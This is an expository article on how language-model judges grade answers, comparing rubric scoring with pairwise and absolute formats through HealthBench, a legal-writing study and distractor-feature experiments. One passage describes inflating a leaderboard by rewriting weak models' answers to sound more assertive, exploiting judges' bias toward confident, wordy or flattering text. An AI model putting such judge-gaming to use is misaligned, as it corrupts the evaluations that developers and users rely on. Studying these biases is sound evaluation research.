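# Rubric and aspect grading by language-model judges, compared with forced-choice verdicts, and the effect of alignment

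## The formats in which a language model grades, and the training behind it

Developers of language models have far more text to grade than people have time to read, and other language models now do much of the grading. Researchers call a model used this way a judge, and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". A judge may grade one text, such as a chatbot's reply to a medical question, or compare several, such as two summaries of the same report. Judges' verdicts determine rankings on leaderboards, and developers also use them as rewards when training the next model.

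*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of language-model judging, writes the operation as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J reads n candidate texts and returns a result R. The number of texts the judge reads at once and the form of the result determine the grading format, and the formula leaves both open. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists the possible forms of the result as a number, a label, a ranking, a preference or a rationale in ordinary language.

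The format limits what a judge can report. A judge that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that A is better written but factually wrong. The known faults of language-model judges have at least two possible sources, and each needs different evidence. Some faults may come from such narrow formats and disappear in wider ones. Others may come from the model itself, particularly from alignment, the training after pretraining that makes a model follow instructions and produce answers people prefer.

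### From a single label to a full rubric

The narrowest formats are forced choices, in which the judge returns one item from a small fixed set and no separate verdicts on individual criteria. The item may be a category (such as "acceptable"), the better of two answers (a pairwise preference, with or without the option of a tie) or an ordering of several answers (a ranking). In absolute scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge rates one answer by itself on a scale, such as 1 to 10.

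A rubric is a written list of criteria, each with points or described levels. Aspect-level grading separately grades broader qualities such as accuracy, coherence and style. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow terms from educational testing to describe the range of grading formats. Holistic grading gives one overall judgement, analytic grading gives a score for each quality, and atomic grading reduces every criterion to a statement that is either true or false of the answer.

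| Format | The judge's task | What comes back | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category label | Put one answer in a class | One word, such as "acceptable" | Differences within the class; the reasons |
| Absolute score | Rate one answer on a scale | One number | Which qualities raised or lowered the number |
| Pairwise preference | Pick the better of two answers | "A", "B" or, if the prompt permits, "tie" | The size of the gap; whether either answer is any good |
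| Ranking | Put several answers in order | An order | The gaps between neighbours; the quality of the whole set |
| Rubric score | Check one answer against each criterion | A verdict per criterion, and a total | Merits and faults that no criterion mentions |
| Aspect grades | Grade several qualities separately | One grade per quality | The particular facts behind each grade |
| Comparison with written reasons | Explain, then choose | A passage of prose and a choice | Often the prose itself, if software keeps only the choice |

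The loss in the last row is common. For example, the plain pairwise judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and a program then searches the output for the last "A" or "B" marker. Nobody grades the reasoning, though it may have shaped the verdict.

A judge given a rubric may still return only an overall verdict. In *PReMISE* (2026), the judge receives a numbered list of quality dimensions, weighs whichever ones seem relevant and returns a single A or B, which is a forced choice. The rubric judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* gives each answer a pass or fail on every criterion and also names the better answer on that criterion.

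To compare formats, researchers usually convert the results to a common form. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) converts everything to pairwise preferences, so two absolute scores, or two places in a ranking, become a vote for the higher one. This discards the size of the difference. It also assumes that judges are consistent, which is not always true. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes a judge that scores A at 5 and B at 4 but does not pick A when it compares the two side by side. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

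*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that, because of such circular preferences, sorting N answers by pairwise comparison takes on the order of N² comparisons, where a consistent judge would need about N log N. For twenty answers, absolute scoring takes 20 calls, while comparing every pair takes 190, or 380 if each pair runs in both orders to offset position bias, a preference for an option because of where it appears in the prompt.

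### One pair of answers through every format

Suppose somebody asks how to treat a small burn at home, and the rubric for the question has five criteria:

- +5: tells the person to cool the burn under running water
- +3: lists the signs that call for a doctor
- +2: recommends a clean, loose dressing
- +1: mentions ordinary pain relief
- −3: recommends putting ice on the burn

Answer A is long. It covers the running water, the warning signs and the pain relief, and also recommends ice. Answer B is short and covers the water and the dressing.

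The positive points add up to 11. A earns 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 and loses 3 for the ice, which leaves 6 of 11, or 0.55. B earns 5 + 2 = 7 of 11, or 0.64, so B ranks first under the rubric.

A pairwise judge works without the points. If it favours breadth, it may well choose A, which offers three pieces of sound advice to B's two, and the verdict "A" would not record the ice. Absolute scoring might give both answers a 7. A category label might be "acceptable" for both, or "unsafe" for A, depending on the judge's threshold. A ranking that included a useless third answer would put that answer last and leave the order of A and B unchanged. Aspect grades out of 5 could be 2 for accuracy and 4 for completeness for A, and 5 and 3 for B, which would record the trade-off but not its cause. A judge that writes its reasons could mention the ice and still choose A.

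The rubric's order isn't necessarily the true one. B wins by one point because the person who wrote the rubric set the penalty at 3. With a penalty of 2 the answers tie, and with a penalty of 1 A wins by 8 to 7. The order also depends on whether the judge notices the ice. If it doesn't, A scores 9 of 11, or 0.82, and wins. So when a rubric and a pairwise judge disagree, one of them may be wrong, or they may be giving weight to different things.

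### The HealthBench scoring rule

The arithmetic above follows HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, a little under ten each. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, who adapted part of the benchmark for Japan, give the rule as follows. The score for a case is the sum of the points for the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the largest possible sum of positive points. The model's overall score is the mean over cases, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. In symbols:

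$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} z_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij}, 0)}, \qquad \text{score} = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\right)\right)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of points for criterion j of conversation i, a nonzero value from −10 to +10, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise.

Penalties lower the numerator but don't change the denominator, so a single answer can score below zero, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, a company's evaluation of its own medical assistant. A clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding will not stop. The rubric shown awards 10 points for an early call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for specific dosing, and deducts 10 for failing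 to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant's answer earned the 7 points and lost 10, for a score of −3 out of 25, or −0.12.

Ravichandran and colleagues then clip each answer's score, so that −0.12 becomes 0, while Hisada and colleagues clip only the mean. Two answers scoring −0.4 and 0.8 average 0.4 under the first method and 0.2 under the second. Clipping only the mean seems to be the correct reading. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, ran the benchmark's reference scorer that way and got 0.157 for GPT-4.1 on the benchmark's hard subset, close to OpenAI's published 0.16.

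The wording of criteria can also complicate grading. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints part of a rubric for answering a user with a sore neck. An answer gets 9 points for direct instruction on relief and posture, and loses 5 for *not* advising the user to see a professional if certain symptoms worsen. The judge has to mark the second criterion "met" when that advice is missing, which lowers the answer's score.

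Other rubrics calculate scores differently. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts each penalty into a credit for avoiding the fault. The burn question is then worth 14 points, of which A gets 9 (0.64) and B gets 10 (0.71). This adds the same constant to both totals, so it never changes the order within one question, but it raises absolute scores and can change averages across questions. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) lets the judge mark criteria on some dimensions as met, partial, omission or error, worth 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 of a criterion's points. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) uses no points and passes an output only if every check is answered "yes", so both burn answers fail.

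### A rubric as a series of small choices

The judge makes a simple decision on each criterion behind these totals. In the HealthBench procedure that Flathers and colleagues reused, a separate call to the judge returns true or false for each criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also defines the task as assigning one binary label to one criterion. When a criterion has described levels from 1 to 5, the judge chooses among five options.

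A rubric judge therefore still makes forced choices, but it makes many of them, about smaller questions, and arithmetic outside the model combines the results. The two families of format differ partly in how finely they divide the judgement and partly in who weighs the parts. A pairwise judge determines how much the ice matters, whereas the rubric's author sets that weight beforehand.

The faults of forced choices can therefore recur when a judge grades individual criteria. Position bias can return when a prompt lists the levels of a criterion in order. When one call covers several qualities, an overall impression can also affect the individual grades, which psychologists call the halo effect. Narrow questions can also be hard to judge. When pairs of physicians independently judged whether answers met the criteria of Hisada and colleagues, they agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared items, with a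 kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.51.

Grading each criterion separately limits the effect of an isolated mistake. A wrong judgement on the ice changes the score by 3 points out of 11, whereas a mistake in a pairwise comparison makes the whole verdict wrong. Separate grading protects less against a consistent bias. If a judge is slightly too inclined to answer "met", the bias affects every criterion, and adding up the scores does not cancel it.

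### Pretraining, instruction tuning and preference tuning

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model mainly continues the text it is given. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated text about online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained version of that base model, answers in two sentences.

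Two kinds of training account for most of the difference. Instruction tuning is supervised training on example instructions with good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but in texts where a question gets an answer. Lambert credits this stage mainly with teaching format. Preference tuning uses judgements about which of two responses is better. It works on whole responses and teaches the model what to avoid as well as what to imitate. Many recent models are also trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which is another possible source of a judge's habits.

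The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or sometimes other models, compare pairs of answers. Each record holds a prompt x, the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. Developers then train a reward model, which assigns a number r to any answer, and it is this number that the language model learns to raise. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) writes out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards:

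$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters φ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the pairwise loss:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

If the reward model scores the two answers equally, it gives the recorded choice a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13 and training makes a large correction.

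Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the reward can be written in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so developers can substitute this expression into the pairwise loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

The loss depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a reward as an absolute measurement. Pairwise data alone do not determine what a score of 7 out of 10 should mean.

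Pairwise records also contain little information about criteria. If an annotator looks at the burn answers and picks A for its breadth, the record will show A over B and nothing about ice. The reward model has to infer what people were choosing from many such records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions richer formats, including rankings, ratings, annotations by rule and written critiques, but adds that pairs remain common because they are simple and fit the probability models. Lambert reports that even when annotators give grades, these are usually reduced to one chosen and one rejected answer. Meta's Llama 2 training also used the size of the gap between grades, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

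A preference-tuned model has learned from much the same kind of verdict that a pairwise judge returns, which is one overall choice. Any distortions from alignment might therefore show up in forced choices and fade when a rubric splits the question into criteria. But training on overall choices might just as well leave the model with a general preference, perhaps for long and confident answers, that affects its verdict on every criterion. This description of training is also becoming dated, as Chen and colleagues describe many studies since 2025 that use rubric scores themselves as the training reward.

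### A bias in an aligned judge, and a bias caused by alignment

Most experiments on judges test only aligned models, and the panel of Flathers and colleagues is typical. Against a grand mean of 0.524, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 0.077 too generously and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 0.045 too harshly. These differences between aligned judges are real and matter to anyone who uses the scores, but they don't show whether the generosity came from the pretraining text, the instruction data, the preference data, or the way a particular model responds to a particular prompt.

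A before-and-after comparison tests a model on the same items before and after a training stage. If the tuned model has a bias that the base model lacks, the training between them produced it. With saved copies from each stage, researchers can separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of preference tuning.

Even then, causal claims need care. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied instruction tuning and cognitive biases, such as letting a conclusion's believability affect the judgment of whether an argument is valid. It did not study grading, but the same design can be applied to it. The paper's bias scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no systematic bias. On one belief-bias test, instruction tuning shifted two models' scores in opposite directions. OLMo-7B went from 0.04 to −0.32, and T5-11B went from −0.03 to 0.50.

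The two models also differed in their instruction data, so either the data or the base model could explain the contrast. Itzhak and colleagues therefore swapped the datasets and trained each combination of base model and dataset with three random seeds. On the biases where the original models had shown opposite effects, most OLMo-based models stayed negative and most T5-based models stayed positive, regardless of the dataset. Across 32 biases, models with the same base also resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which measures how cleanly groups separate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 for grouping by base model and 0.028 for grouping by dataset. They conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining and that tuning modifies how they appear.

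A silhouette score of 0.104 indicates weak separation. The controlled experiment used only two base models and an approximation to full training that needs less compute. The bias scores of its retrained copies correlated only moderately with those of the original models, at 0.49 and 0.59. However, fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped by base model.

If the conclusion holds, alignment caused the bias on that belief-bias test, in the sense that the base models scored near zero and the tuned ones did not. But it would be wrong to expect a different instruction dataset to remove the bias, since its direction seems to depend on the base model. Comparing models before and after tuning supports the claim that alignment caused the bias, but cannot settle whether a different dataset would remove it. Because results vary across seeds, comparing one base model with one tuned copy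 also gives only weak evidence.

A base model that drifts from a question about presidents to plant varieties may also fail to return a grade, and a bias score near zero may reflect noise rather than even-handedness. One way around this is to read the probabilities that the base model assigns to each permitted answer. This works equally well for a choice between "A" and "B" and for a single yes-or-no criterion, so it can be used with atomic rubrics. A comparison with written reasons is harder to test this way, because the base model has to write the reasons before there is a verdict to measure.

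## Rubric scores and pairwise preferences on the same legal work

When a rubric and a pairwise comparison disagree, it is hard to tell which is right, because there is rarely an independent record of which answer is better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to create such a record by generating legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers and language-model judges then graded the documents in both formats. Pairwise comparison recovered the intended order almost perfectly, while the rubrics barely recovered it.

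### The tasks, the answers and the lawyers

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection of 100 assignments that the legal AI company Harvey compiled in 2024. Sixteen concern transactions and fourteen concern litigation. One task is to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another is to draft questions for a first interview with a defendant. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it. Each rubric has 2 to 26 criteria, which add points for substance, structure and style and subtract points for hallucinations, irrelevant material and other faults.

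Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers generated 50 answers for each task at each level, so the result would not depend on a single unusually good or bad one.

Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, graded the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The format alternated from task to task, so no lawyer graded the same task both ways. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences in about 242 hours of work.

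### From verdicts to an ordering

For each task, Yang and colleagues averaged the total rubric scores at each level and ranked the three averages. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the pairwise votes, with a strength for each level instead of a reward for each answer. A gap of 0.69 between two strengths, for example, means a two-in-three chance that a lawyer prefers the stronger level.

Spearman's rank correlation then measures how well each order matches the intended one. With three levels and no ties it reduces to

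$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{4}$$

where d is the difference between a level's intended rank and its recovered rank. The intended order scores 1, an order with one neighbouring pair swapped scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1. Random orders average 0.

For the lawyers, the mean correlation across the 30 tasks was 0.908 for comparison and 0.150 for rubrics, a difference of 0.758 (95% confidence interval 0.494 to 1.021). Comparison ranked excellent work above good work in 25 of the 30 tasks, and good above intermediate in 28. Rubric averages did so in 16 and 18 tasks, respectively, when about 15 would be expected by chance.

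A second measure, the pairwise win rate, is the share of pairs in which the lawyer preferred the higher-level answer or gave it the higher score. It doesn't pool the verdicts, and it counts a rubric tie as half. The win rate was 66.9% with comparison and 54.2% with rubrics, a difference of 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6). Comparison was also quicker, with a median of 1.92 minutes per judgement against 4.73 minutes per rubric score.

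The two measures give very different impressions of the same data because one of them pools many votes. Each pair of levels within a task received about 17 votes. If each vote is right 67% of the time and the votes are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. So 0.908 reflects the combined judgment of many lawyers, while 66.9% is closer to what a client would get from one. Pooling rubric scores also removes noise, but the averages converge on the order the rubric rewards, which may not be the intended one.

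### The same work graded by language models

Yang and colleagues gave the same material to GPT-5.4. The model's mean correlation with the intended order was 0.421 for comparison and −0.250 for rubrics, so its rubric scores tended to put the levels in the wrong order. They extended the test to eight judges from several providers, and every one had a higher win rate with comparison than with rubrics. The table shows five of these judges alongside the lawyers.

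| Grader | Win rate, comparison | Win rate, rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Agreement with the lawyers is a separate measure from recovery of the intended order. GPT-5.4's orderings had a mean correlation with the lawyers' orderings of 0.200 for rubrics and 0.375 for comparison, while GPT-5.4-mini's had 0.242 and 0.611. The low rubric correlations are unsurprising because the lawyers' own rubric orderings were close to random with respect to the levels, which made them hard to match. GPT-5.4's 0.375 is more concerning because the lawyers' comparisons gave a clear and nearly correct order.

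Four of the five judges in the table beat the lawyers at comparison, but the win rates can't distinguish good legal judgement from a preference for longer answers. In the pairs the lawyers compared, the longer answer was also the higher-level one 99.3% of the time, so a program that only counted words would have beaten every grader in the table.

Some evidence suggests that surface features influence preferences. Yang and colleagues tried to predict preferences from word count, sentence length, readability and the number of headings and list items. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the lawyers more than GPT-5.4 did, but its preferences were also the easiest to predict, so some of that agreement may come from a shared response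 to length and layout.

The study tests only aligned models as judges, so it shows how they behave in the two formats but not how alignment changed that behavior. The lawyers also did better with comparison, so alignment isn't needed to explain the direction of the gap. It might help explain the size, since the gap is 13 points for the lawyers and 17 to 43 for the judges in the table, but only a comparison of models before and after alignment could show whether alignment widened it.

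### Ties and penalties in the rubric totals

Most criteria did not distinguish the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared the lawyers' scores on each criterion that awards points, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between excellent and intermediate answers, the excellent one received more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%, a slight difference in the expected direction. The lawyers' total scores were spread across the whole available range but had little relation to the intended levels.

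For GPT-5.4, penalties made matters worse. The better answers did earn more positive points, but they also lost more:

| Level | Positive points | Deductions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | −1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | −2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | −3.0 | 7.3 |

The net column subtracts deductions from the points awarded, and excellent answers rank lowest in it. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores rank good answers above intermediate ones in 22 tasks instead of 15, excellent above good in 17 instead of 7, and excellent above intermediate in 25 instead of 11.

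The instructions to the judge probably contribute to this. GPT-5.4 gives a yes or no for each positive criterion, so an answer can earn those points only once. For each negative criterion, it counts the occurrences and deducts points for every one. A long answer can therefore gain only a fixed maximum, with no limit on how many points it can lose. Under the HealthBench rule, by contrast, a penalty applies at most once. The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, but their deductions were only about 1.6 times as large, so they may have contained fewer faults per word.

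Those deductions may not have been mistakes. If the longer answers did contain more irrelevant passages or invented details, the judge was right to subtract points, and the intended order is suspect. Yang and colleagues don't report checking individual deductions against a lawyer's reading.

The lawyers and GPT-5.4 both did badly with the rubrics, but penalties, the main fault that Yang and colleagues found in GPT-5.4's totals, explain very little of the lawyers' results. Without deductions, the lawyers' average scores put good above intermediate in 19 tasks instead of 18, and excellent above intermediate in 19 instead of 17. The number of tasks with excellent above good stayed at 16.

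Dropping penalties altogether would also be a poor fix. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a Polish study in which a language-model judge received an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The judge gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them between 8 and 37 and failed all three, because each contained an error serious enough to fail it outright. A score that only adds points cannot reflect such an error. Nagl recommends that examiners define these errors in advance and give a reason for each deduction. Nobody has tested whether that would have changed the Polish result.

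### Did the rubrics measure what separated the levels?

Concluding from these results that rubrics are weak in general means relying on the constructed levels. An answer counts as "excellent" here because somebody asked Claude for an answer that was excellent on six qualities. If the rubrics measured something else, their low correlation with the levels doesn't show that they measured it badly.

Yang and colleagues examined this in five randomly chosen rubrics with 84 items in total. GPT-5.4 sorted the items, with manual validation, and matched 67 of them (80%) to one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. The rubrics therefore contained little about nuance, depth or willingness to take a position. Suppose a memo earns a point for mentioning the deadline for filing an objection. An intermediate memo and an excellent one would probably both earn it, even if only one explains what happens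 when the client misses the deadline. Given criteria like this, it is unsurprising that three-quarters of comparisons ended in a tie.

The researchers' check of the quality levels also seems to favour comparison, because it was pairwise and they report no equivalent check with rubric scores before they settled on the levels. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of varying quality and judged the one they used realistic. GPT-5.4 then compared adjacent levels, preferring excellent to good in 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate in 67 of 100. Other ways of creating the levels gave agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers passed them over so that comparison wouldn't be too easy.

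Moving from rubric scoring to comparison also changed two things at once. The model judge saw two answers side by side instead of one alone, and it applied its own standard instead of somebody else's, because its comparison prompt contains the task and the documents but no rubric. Separating the two effects would require judges to compare pairs using the rubric, or to give single answers an overall score without it.

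Length is the most serious difficulty, and Yang and colleagues tested its effect directly. They took pairs that lawyers had already judged, kept the excellent answer, and regenerated the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the target for the regenerated answer was 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of the new pairs. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

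To interpret the drop, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Write Q for the part of the advantage that has nothing to do with length and L for the part that does:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving with the two win rates gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0. So about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length, and the excellent answer would win 57.0% of comparisons between answers of equal length. The interval for Q is wide, from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

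That 57.0% is not far above the 54.2% the lawyers achieved with rubrics on the full set of pairs. The two figures come from different pairs, and no one scored the lengthened answers with the rubrics, so the difference between them does not measure the true advantage of comparison. Still, this test makes the large gap in the main result look much less secure.

The lawyers may have been judging more than length. A longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and asking Claude for 3,000 words instead of 1,000 may produce a better memo as well as a longer one. In the original data, lawyers chose the higher-level answer about as often when the gap in length was large as when it was small. The win rate was 64.0% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. Perhaps lawyers respond to which answer is longer but not to how much longer it is.

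In pairwise comparisons, lawyers with 20 or more years in practice chose the higher-level answer 55.7% of the time, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. Lawyers with long experience may also be less impressed by answers a model writes when prompted to be excellent.

For GPT-5.4, the difference between formats doesn't seem to come from the uniform quality levels. The three levels raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real documents are usually strong in some respects and weak in others. Yang and colleagues therefore generated answers with mixed profiles, such as deep analysis with imprecise wording, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs in both formats. Its win rate was 58% with comparison and 45% with rubrics, about the same gap as before. This test covered only one aligned judge and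 no lawyers.

### Which is better, and what was achieved

Nagl considers pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking answers by quality, and cites a study of essays in which pairwise ranking also beat absolute scoring. He criticizes *JudgmentBench* because nobody had validated its rubrics against graded answers. He also objects that real answers differ in which legal issues they address, which rubrics are good at recording. He acknowledges that his own work on rubric judges may influence his reading.

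Nagl's main objection to comparison would stand even if the 0.908 were beyond dispute. A preference ranks one answer against another, but it gives the student no feedback on what was missing and does not yield a grade that holds when the cohort changes. In the Bradley–Terry model, Yang and colleagues require the three strengths for each task to add up to zero, so three bad memos and three excellent ones can receive the same strengths if the lawyers divide their votes in the same way. The best of the bad memos then ranks first, and nothing in the result shows that it should fail. German examination law, Nagl's main example, entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, which a bare "A" does not supply.

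A comparison can establish which of two answers is better, while a rubric score is meant to establish how well an answer met a standard fixed beforehand. *JudgmentBench* tested both formats on how well they identify the better answer. It didn't measure whether a total of 7 out of 12 was correct, and a high rank correlation wouldn't show that. As Nagl points out, grades could correlate perfectly with the correct ones and still all be three points too high. An error like that wouldn't change the ranking, but it could change who passes.

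Rubric judges look much better in studies that use examiners' grades as the reference. Nagl reports that giving GPT-5 a sample solution and a grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders from 0.58 to 0.91 on German public-law exams and from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal-law exams. The statistic corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so the benefit isn't reliable even between closely related models.

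*JudgmentBench* did not test pairwise comparison using the rubric. The closest evidence comes from *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), which tested language-model grading on exams in four subjects at leading US law schools. It found correlations with the professor's grades of up to 0.93 when the model had a detailed rubric. Nagl reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric and 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt. Comparing answers in pairs with the rubric worked no better than scoring them one at a time with it.

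That result suggests that much of the gap in *JudgmentBench* may come from the standard the graders applied rather than from comparing. The evidence isn't decisive, because it rests on four exams and 205 student scripts. The professor who wrote the rubric also presumably had the same standard in mind when grading, which would favour any method that used the rubric. *JudgmentBench* is biased in the opposite direction, because its levels came from a prompt about general qualities and a pairwise judge helped to confirm them. The judges in the German and American studies were aligned models too, so neither shows how alignment affects the choice of format.

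Yang and colleagues still value rubric scores for showing why one answer beats another, and they suggest that graders might use a rubric as a guide while comparing answers. Nagl mentions that graders could also compare each new answer with fixed reference answers and give a reason for every criterion, though he says this is untested. If the reference answers had known grades, the result would no longer depend on who else sat the exam.

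## Distracting features under pairwise and absolute scoring

Length and intended quality were almost inseparable in the legal study. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, holding the quality of an answer fixed and changing a feature that shouldn't affect the judgment. With four language-model judges, pairwise preferences changed in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in about 9%.

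### The same content in a different manner

Tripathi and colleagues call an irrelevant but appealing property a distractor feature. They tested assertiveness (confident, authoritative phrasing), prolixity (wordy, elaborate language) and sycophancy (flattery and excessive politeness). A language model rewrote answers to add each feature, with instructions to keep every fact and number, including the wrong ones. In one example, the original answer is that 15 people boarded a bus at the terminal, when the correct number is 38. The assertive version reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

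The main test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six older chatbots. The judge compared two original answers, then compared them again after the researchers rewrote the losing one. A flip was counted if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. Flips measure changes in the verdict, not errors, because the first verdict may have been wrong.

In the pairwise format, the judge chose A, B or a tie, with its probabilities from both answer orders combined to offset position bias. In the absolute format, it scored each answer from 1 to 7. Averaged over judges and features, the flip rate was 35.2% in the pairwise format and 9.3% in the absolute format. The lowest pairwise rate for any judge and feature was 25.5%, more than twice the highest absolute rate of 12%. The three features had almost the same effect.

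A second dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, has 400 tasks, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The original and rewritten answers were both meant to follow every rule, and the prompt told the judge to grade only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Flips, absolute | Flips, pairwise | Ties, absolute | Ties, pairwise |
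|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The flips come from MT-Bench, and the ties come from the formatting tasks. The pairwise judges almost never used the tie option, although the prompt included one and an instruction to ignore length.

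Tripathi and colleagues then tried to manipulate a leaderboard by making the answers of its three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models climbed sharply under pairwise judging and moved less under absolute scoring. However, the paper lists GPT-4 among the low-ranked models under absolute scoring, along with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B. That would put GPT-4 below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model, so the absolute ranking seems poor even though it was harder to manipulate.

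### How an irrelevant difference settles a comparison

*The Comparative Trap* (2025) reports the same pattern as *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, with pairwise judging strengthening preferences for verbosity and authoritative tone. It argues that absolute scoring is less affected because the judge sees each answer on its own. This is plausible because when two answers follow the same rules, the rules give no reason to prefer either, and a judge that rarely declares a tie will choose based on whatever difference remains.

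The gap could also arise without any difference in how the judge reads the answers. Suppose the judge forms an unrounded impression S of an answer y, and the distractor adds a small amount b:

$$S(y_f) = S(y) + b$$

When two answers are equally good, a pairwise judge that never declares a tie will prefer the altered one whenever the bias b is above zero. An absolute judge has to report a whole number, so if b is 0.2 and its impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, the reported score changes in only 20% of cases. Flips on MT-Bench are harder still, because an answer that lost by 5 to 6 has to reach 7 to win.

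Tripathi and colleagues weighted each possible score by the probability the judge assigned to it, which should reduce this effect. But weighted scores are fractions that would rarely match exactly, so the high tie rates imply some rounding.

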